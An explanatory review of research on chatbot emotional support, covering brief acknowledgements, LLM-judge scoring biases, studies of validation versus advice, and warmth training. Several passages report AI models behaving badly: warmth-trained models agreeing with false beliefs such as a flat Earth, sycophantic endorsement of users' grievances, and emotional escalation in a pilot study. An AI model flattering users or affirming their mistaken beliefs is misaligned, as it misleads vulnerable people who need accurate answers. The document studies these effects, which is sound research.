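| PsyDial-D4 (Chinese) | Anonymised online counselling | 90,031 | 4.0% |
| Four synthetic datasets combined | Written by language models | 911,276 | 0.008% |

The synthetic datasets contain 74 brief acknowledgements, such as "mm-hm", in over 900,000 turns. The text-based human datasets are the fairest comparison for a chatbot, because people say "mm-hm" more often than they type it. Counsellors in those datasets still used brief acknowledgements about once every 20 to 25 turns.

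Qi then chose about 300 points in each language where the human counsellor had given a brief acknowledgement, and had models write the next turn. A general prompt asked only for the counsellor's next response. A second prompt told the model to rely mainly on very short replies while the client was describing feelings or experiences. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rated the quality of each reply with a prompt from earlier research and separately rated, from 0 to 5, how likely it was to interrupt the client.

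| Writer | Brief acknowledgements | Quality (higher is better) | Interruption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, general prompt (Chinese) | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed (Chinese) | 97.2% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellors (Chinese) | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, general prompt (Japanese) | 0% | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed (Japanese) | 82.0% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Human counsellors (Japanese) | 100% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

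Qi tested a small Llama 3 model in English, and it went from 0% to 95.0% when instructed. Its quality score fell from 1.98 to 0.73, while real counsellors scored 0.68.

The scoring formula explains how this happens. Judges give up to 2 points for comprehensiveness (C), 3 for professionalism (P), 3 for authenticity (A) and 1 for safety (S), and the quality score is the average:

Q = (C + P + A + S) / 4

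The highest possible score is 9/4, or 2.25. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 came close to that with the general prompt and lost most of it when instructed to be brief:

- general prompt: (2.00 + 2.96 + 2.97 + 1.00) / 4 = 2.23
- instructed: (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.50 + 0.97) / 4 = 0.41

Professionalism accounts for 39% of the drop in average score from long replies to short ones, authenticity for 34%, and comprehensiveness for about 27%. A reply like "mm-hm" predictably gets almost nothing for comprehensiveness, but without that criterion the long replies would still average 2.31 and the short ones 0.53. The judges marked short replies down as unprofessional and inauthentic even when they came from a real counsellor, whose replies averaged 0.59 out of 3 for authenticity. The judges also scored all the replies to a conversation together, so "mm-hm" appeared beside full paragraphs, which may have made it look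 worse.

The interruption score has the opposite bias. To assign it, the judges also read what the client said next, and the client had carried on after a brief acknowledgement, so almost any longer reply will look like an interruption. Across the models and datasets, replies with higher interruption scores also had higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.89), so a developer who improved one score would probably worsen the other.

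The Japanese results include KokoroChat-Full, a version of the model Llama-3.1-Swallow trained on human counselling role-plays. The training raised its rate of brief acknowledgements from 2.7% to 82.7% and cut its interruption score from 2.63 to 0.32, but its quality score fell from 1.40 to 0.69. Someone choosing between the two by quality score would pick the original model, even though KokoroChat-Full behaves more like the counsellors.

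Qi's test does not measure whether a model can tell when a brief acknowledgement is appropriate. Every conversation had reached a point where a counsellor gave one, so a model that answered "mm-hm" to everything would score 100%. GPT-5.4's 97.2% therefore shows only that it can follow the instruction. Qi notes that overusing these replies could irritate people. Someone who sent the promotion message and got back only "I see", for example, might reasonably feel ignored. No clients or counselling experts rated the results.

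Other rubrics penalise length instead. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tells its LLM judge that very long replies may stress someone who is already distressed. The judge is to reduce a winning reply's advantage by one level if it runs to 300 to 480 words, and a longer reply needs significantly better content to win. This would penalise replies as long as those Llama 3.1 wrote in the study by Saha and colleagues, but would rarely affect the models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested, whose replies averaged between 120 and 234 words. A list of suggestions can also avoid the penalty, since it easily fits within 300 words.

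### What each measure can detect

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot to answer the promotion message with two suggestions instead of six, but keeps the validation the same. The change may or may not affect the evaluation result, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Would it detect the change? | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy or helpfulness rating | Only if readers like the new reply more or less | Whether they reacted to the advice, the length or the tone |
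| Choice between the old and new replies | Only if readers prefer one | Whether the person in distress would choose the same one |
| Presence rate of advice | No, because both replies contain some | How much advice there is |
| Sentence share of advice | Yes | Whether the person wanted less |
| Separate scores for emotional support and practical advice | Probably | How much of the reply each takes up |
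| Quality score that includes comprehensiveness | Probably, as a loss of quality | Whether the missing suggestions were useful |
| Interruption score | Perhaps not, because both replies take over the conversation | Whether the person had finished and wanted an answer |
| The person's own account of what they wanted and received | Yes, if the change brings the reply closer to what they wanted or further from it | Which words made the difference |

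Only the last measure can detect a support gap, and it is the hardest to collect. Combined with the sentence share, it could show whether people who wanted comfort were more satisfied with two suggestions than with six, and whether people who wanted a plan found two too few.

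## Whether people are better off with validation or with advice

People who complain that chatbots give too much advice usually assume that more comfort would help them more. Researchers can test this by measuring how people rate a reply right after reading it, how their mood changes during the exchange, and how they are doing days or weeks later. The results may differ. Someone might rate the purely validating reply to the promotion message highly and feel calmer that evening, but still not know a month later why someone else got the job.

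### Practical suggestions and immediate mood

Research by the universities of Manchester and Durham, published in the journal *Emotion*, challenges the assumption most directly. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants in total. The researchers compared comforting messages written by people with messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to everyday scenarios, such as losing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Participants didn't know who had written each message, although many guessed correctly.

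When the scenario involved anger or fear, participants found the models' messages more supportive and felt more positive, for example calmer or happier, after reading them. For sadness, the two kinds of message worked equally well.

Validation did not explain the models' advantage. According to Durham University, adding or removing a line such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful people perceived the messages to be, so this result concerns an immediate rating. Specific suggestions that people could act on improved emotional outcomes, whether a person or a model had written them.

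*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, gives more detail on four of the studies. In the one on validation, which had 196 participants, people's mood improved more when they found a message supportive, but validation itself did not predict improvement. Feeling supported may matter, then, even if validating sentences don't produce that feeling. But people might also judge a message more supportive because they feel better after reading it.

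The suggestions that helped included breathing techniques, step-by-step ways to reframe a thought, and practical next steps. A breathing exercise counts as advice, but it helps with the distress rather than the problem that caused it. The studies therefore show that a reply can lean towards informational support and still help emotionally, but not that someone who has lost a promotion will feel better after learning how to ask for feedback.

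The research covers everyday, non-clinical situations, and its mood results are short-term. The scenarios may also make advice look more useful than it would be in real life. Someone reading about a lost promotion doesn't have to face the manager, and hasn't already tried the advice and seen it fail.

### What validation adds to a conversation

An experiment with people's own troubles did find a benefit from validation. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent work event that had made them angry, then discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds of messages. The chatbot always tried to reframe the event, for example by suggesting that a difficult colleague might have personal problems. In about half of the conversations, it also named the person's emotion, accepted it as legitimate and claimed to share it.

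Li and Shih told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter. They measured participants' anger and general negative mood before and after the conversation. Afterwards, everyone also rated how well the conversation had helped them regulate their anger. All three measures used seven-point scales.

| Stated partner and style | Rated success | Change in anger | Change in negative mood |
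|---|---|---|---|
| AI, reframing only | 3.45 | −0.92 | −0.31 |
| AI, reframing and validation | 3.82 | −1.18 | −0.39 |
| Human, reframing only | 4.03 | −1.24 | −0.48 |
| Human, reframing and validation | 4.30 | −1.49 | −0.60 |

When people knew they were talking to an AI, validation raised the success rating by 0.37 points and reduced anger by a further 0.26 points. Each effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference in general negative mood was small enough to be due to chance. Believing that the partner was human made a larger difference than validation. However, Li and Shih had excluded 87 people who didn't believe Emily Carter was real, so the participants who remained in the groups told that their partner was human may have been more trusting.

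The benefit may not come from validation alone, because the instructions also gave the chatbot lines such as "I feel concerned too" and told it to use exclamation marks to show that it shared the person's feelings. An assistant that is honest about being an AI couldn't follow all of these instructions.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Li and Shih's participants discussed something that had really happened to them and received validation in every message. The effect was also small. A study that split 196 people into two equal groups would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time, so the earlier version of the Manchester research could easily have missed it.

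Other evidence for validation often compares it with something worse than a neutral response. Li and Shih cite a 2011 experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti in which people doing a stressful task received either validating or invalidating responses. Those who received validation had less negative mood and lower heart rate and skin conductance. The difference may be due more to the harm of dismissing people's feelings than to the benefit of validating them. Chatbots also rarely dismiss feelings this way, and few would answer the promotion message by telling the person not to be upset.

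### Feeling heard by an AI

Validation is supposed to make people feel heard. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) describes an early experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which people felt more heard after AI-written responses than after human-written ones, although knowing that an AI had written them reduced the effect. Feeling heard is a judgement about the exchange, so someone can feel heard and still be just as upset.

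Raveendhran and Foulk measured how people felt after receiving support in six studies of 3,341 employed US adults, who imagined or described minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. In the first three studies, people worried less about what the supporter thought of them when the support came from an AI, or when they believed it did, than when it came from a human. Less worry was associated with better well-being. In the other three, people expected little empathy from the AI and rated its support more highly because it exceeded their expectations.

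All these results are self-reports taken immediately after the exchange. The reduced worry is still a plausible advantage for someone who feels worthless and doesn't want a colleague to know. But it depends on who is listening, so an advice-only reply might provide it as well as a validating one.

Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, had 279 people vent and receive AI-written responses, which some of them believed a human had helped with. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts whether or not people believed this. But everyone vented, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the responses from the effects of putting the trouble into words or of time passing.

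### Whether the support fits the trouble

Optimal matching theory predicts that advice helps more when the person can still change the situation. A study that compared how much people's mood improved after validation and after advice could hide this pattern if it grouped all kinds of trouble together.

| Improvement in mood (invented figures) | Situation can still change | Situation can't change | Average |
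|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Comfort | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

On average, advice and validation do almost equally well, but advice is 0.6 points better in one situation and 0.4 points worse in the other. The theory predicts this reversal, and only an experiment that varies both the type of support and the situation can test for it.

The Manchester results tentatively support the theory. The models had an advantage for anger and fear but not for sadness, which more often follows a loss that nobody can reverse. If the advantage came from specific suggestions, it would make sense for it to disappear when people can do less about their situation. But this evidence is indirect, because the study compared models with people, and the emotions may have differed in ways other than how much control people had.

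Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation* summarises research by Pauw and colleagues (2025), who found that people sharing their emotions get the support they want, but that this support isn't necessarily helpful. Closing a support gap may therefore improve satisfaction more than mood. If the person who lost the promotion wants to hear that the boss plays favourites, a chatbot that agrees gives them the support they want but may not help them.

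Psychotherapy research cited by Chiu and colleagues suggests that the order of comfort and advice may matter too. Li and Shih's experiment doesn't test this, because the chatbot validated feelings throughout the conversation. A simple test would compare the combined reply to the promotion message with the same two sentences in reverse order.

### Two to three weeks after the advice

Most of these studies stop when the exchange ends, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) checked on participants again after two to three weeks. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies and interests.

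The eight groups covered every combination of three choices. The researchers told the model either to emphasise safety or not, and to give either specific, actionable advice or general advice. They also either gave it the participant's questionnaire answers and other personal details or withheld them. Participants completed questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep and other aspects of well-being before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score.

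At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The figure was 77.7% when the model had personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. People were less likely to follow advice about careers (64.8%) than about health (73.0%). These are self-reports, so some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

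Despite this, the advice had no measurable lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 points lower among people who had discussed a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 points worse to 0.04 points better. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

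This is the strongest evidence here on later well-being, but it doesn't show that comfort would have worked better. No group received only validation. The comparison chats about hobbies were a pleasant distraction rather than emotional support, and they also contained a fair amount of advice. A single 20-minute conversation would also be unlikely to have a lasting effect on a score that includes sleep and physical symptoms.

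The comparison between actionable and general advice is more relevant to whether chatbots should advise less. The type of advice made no difference to well-being, but this was a weak test because the instructions hardly changed how much the model advised. The density of advice differed by an estimated 0.02 between the actionable and general versions, compared with 0.52 between the personal and hobby conversations.

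Giving the model personal details made the only clear difference. At the follow-up, people whose model had these details scored 0.05 points higher on well-being than people whose model didn't, but no higher than the hobby group. The details didn't increase the amount of advice, so the benefit probably came from advice that suited the person better.

The trial and the Manchester research may both be right. A specific suggestion can make someone feel calmer within minutes without changing how they are doing weeks later.

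### When comfort keeps the distress going

More emotional support has risks too. In co-rumination, two people repeatedly go over a problem and dwell on how bad it feels. Between friends, this can deepen the relationship but worsen the distress. A chatbot could do something similar if it answered every message about the promotion with more validation and another question about the hurt. The person might feel heard but end up more preoccupied than before.

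Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a related problem in a two-day pilot for a study of relationship advice. The model escalated the emotional content of some of the 119 participants' conversations. The researchers changed its instructions before the main study and checked that this fixed the problem. They don't report how often the escalation happened or whether it made anyone feel worse, so the pilot shows that models can heighten emotion but not that this harms users.

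There is more evidence about the effects of endorsement, which GPT-5.6 gave more often when it played a friend. Akbulut and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on sycophantic advice. One, by Cheng and colleagues, found that such advice reduced people's intentions to act prosocially in conflicts. A longer experiment found that exposure over time lowered people's satisfaction with human interaction. Immediate ratings of a reply could miss both effects, because a user could enjoy advice that makes their relationships harder. In the promotion case, someone told that the boss is plainly unfair may feel comforted but go into the meeting less willing to listen.

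### What happens when developers train for warmth

Developers might train a chatbot to sound warmer if it leans too heavily on information. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. The rewritten replies contained more empathy, validating language, informal wording and words such as "we".

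The researchers then trained five models on these replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They added a mistaken belief or a personal statement, such as one expressing sadness, to some of the questions.

The warm models made more errors on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 points on medicine. The increase also depended on what else the user had written.

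| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question and an emotion | 8.9 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| Question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

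Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smaller Llama model on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 7.0 points higher. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

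These results measure the accuracy of replies, not how users felt or fared afterwards. Most of the questions were factual, although Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that the warm models also affirmed users more when giving personal advice. The training changed several features of style at once, so the results can't show whether validation alone would have caused the errors.

The risk is still relevant to distress, since upset people often ask factual questions too. A user who writes that they feel hopeless and have decided to stop their medication because it surely can't be helping needs an accurate answer as well as a kind one. The warm models' extra errors were most frequent in replies to messages that expressed sadness or a mistaken belief, and this message expresses sadness and may include a mistaken belief.

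### Validating the feeling without accepting the account

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything a person says. For example, it can acknowledge that someone is hurt without accepting their explanation of who caused it.

The psychologist Marsha Linehan's account of validation, which Li and Shih summarise, helps to show where the line falls. She describes six levels:

1. listening with full attention
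2. accurately reflecting what the person feels
3. identifying emotions they haven't put into words
4. understanding the emotion in light of their history or circumstances
5. telling them that it makes sense given the situation
6. responding as an equal, not as an authority

The fifth level comes closest to endorsement, because a chatbot usually knows the situation only from the user's description. "Anyone would be angry with a boss who plays favourites" validates the anger by assuming the boss plays favourites. "Anyone would be hurt to lose the job to someone they trained" relies only on facts the user is in a good position to know.

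Current models can separate the two, as GPT-5.6 did when it played a therapist. Lay raters found its replies as a therapist and as a friend about equally helpful, but someone with a grievance of their own may care more than the raters did about whether the chatbot takes their side.

Even with this distinction, a model trained to be warm may still learn to agree too readily, which is the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. It isn't yet known whether this would preserve both qualities. A model that had both might reply to the promotion message: "After six years, it makes sense that this hurts. I don't know why they chose your colleague, but losing this job doesn't make you worthless."
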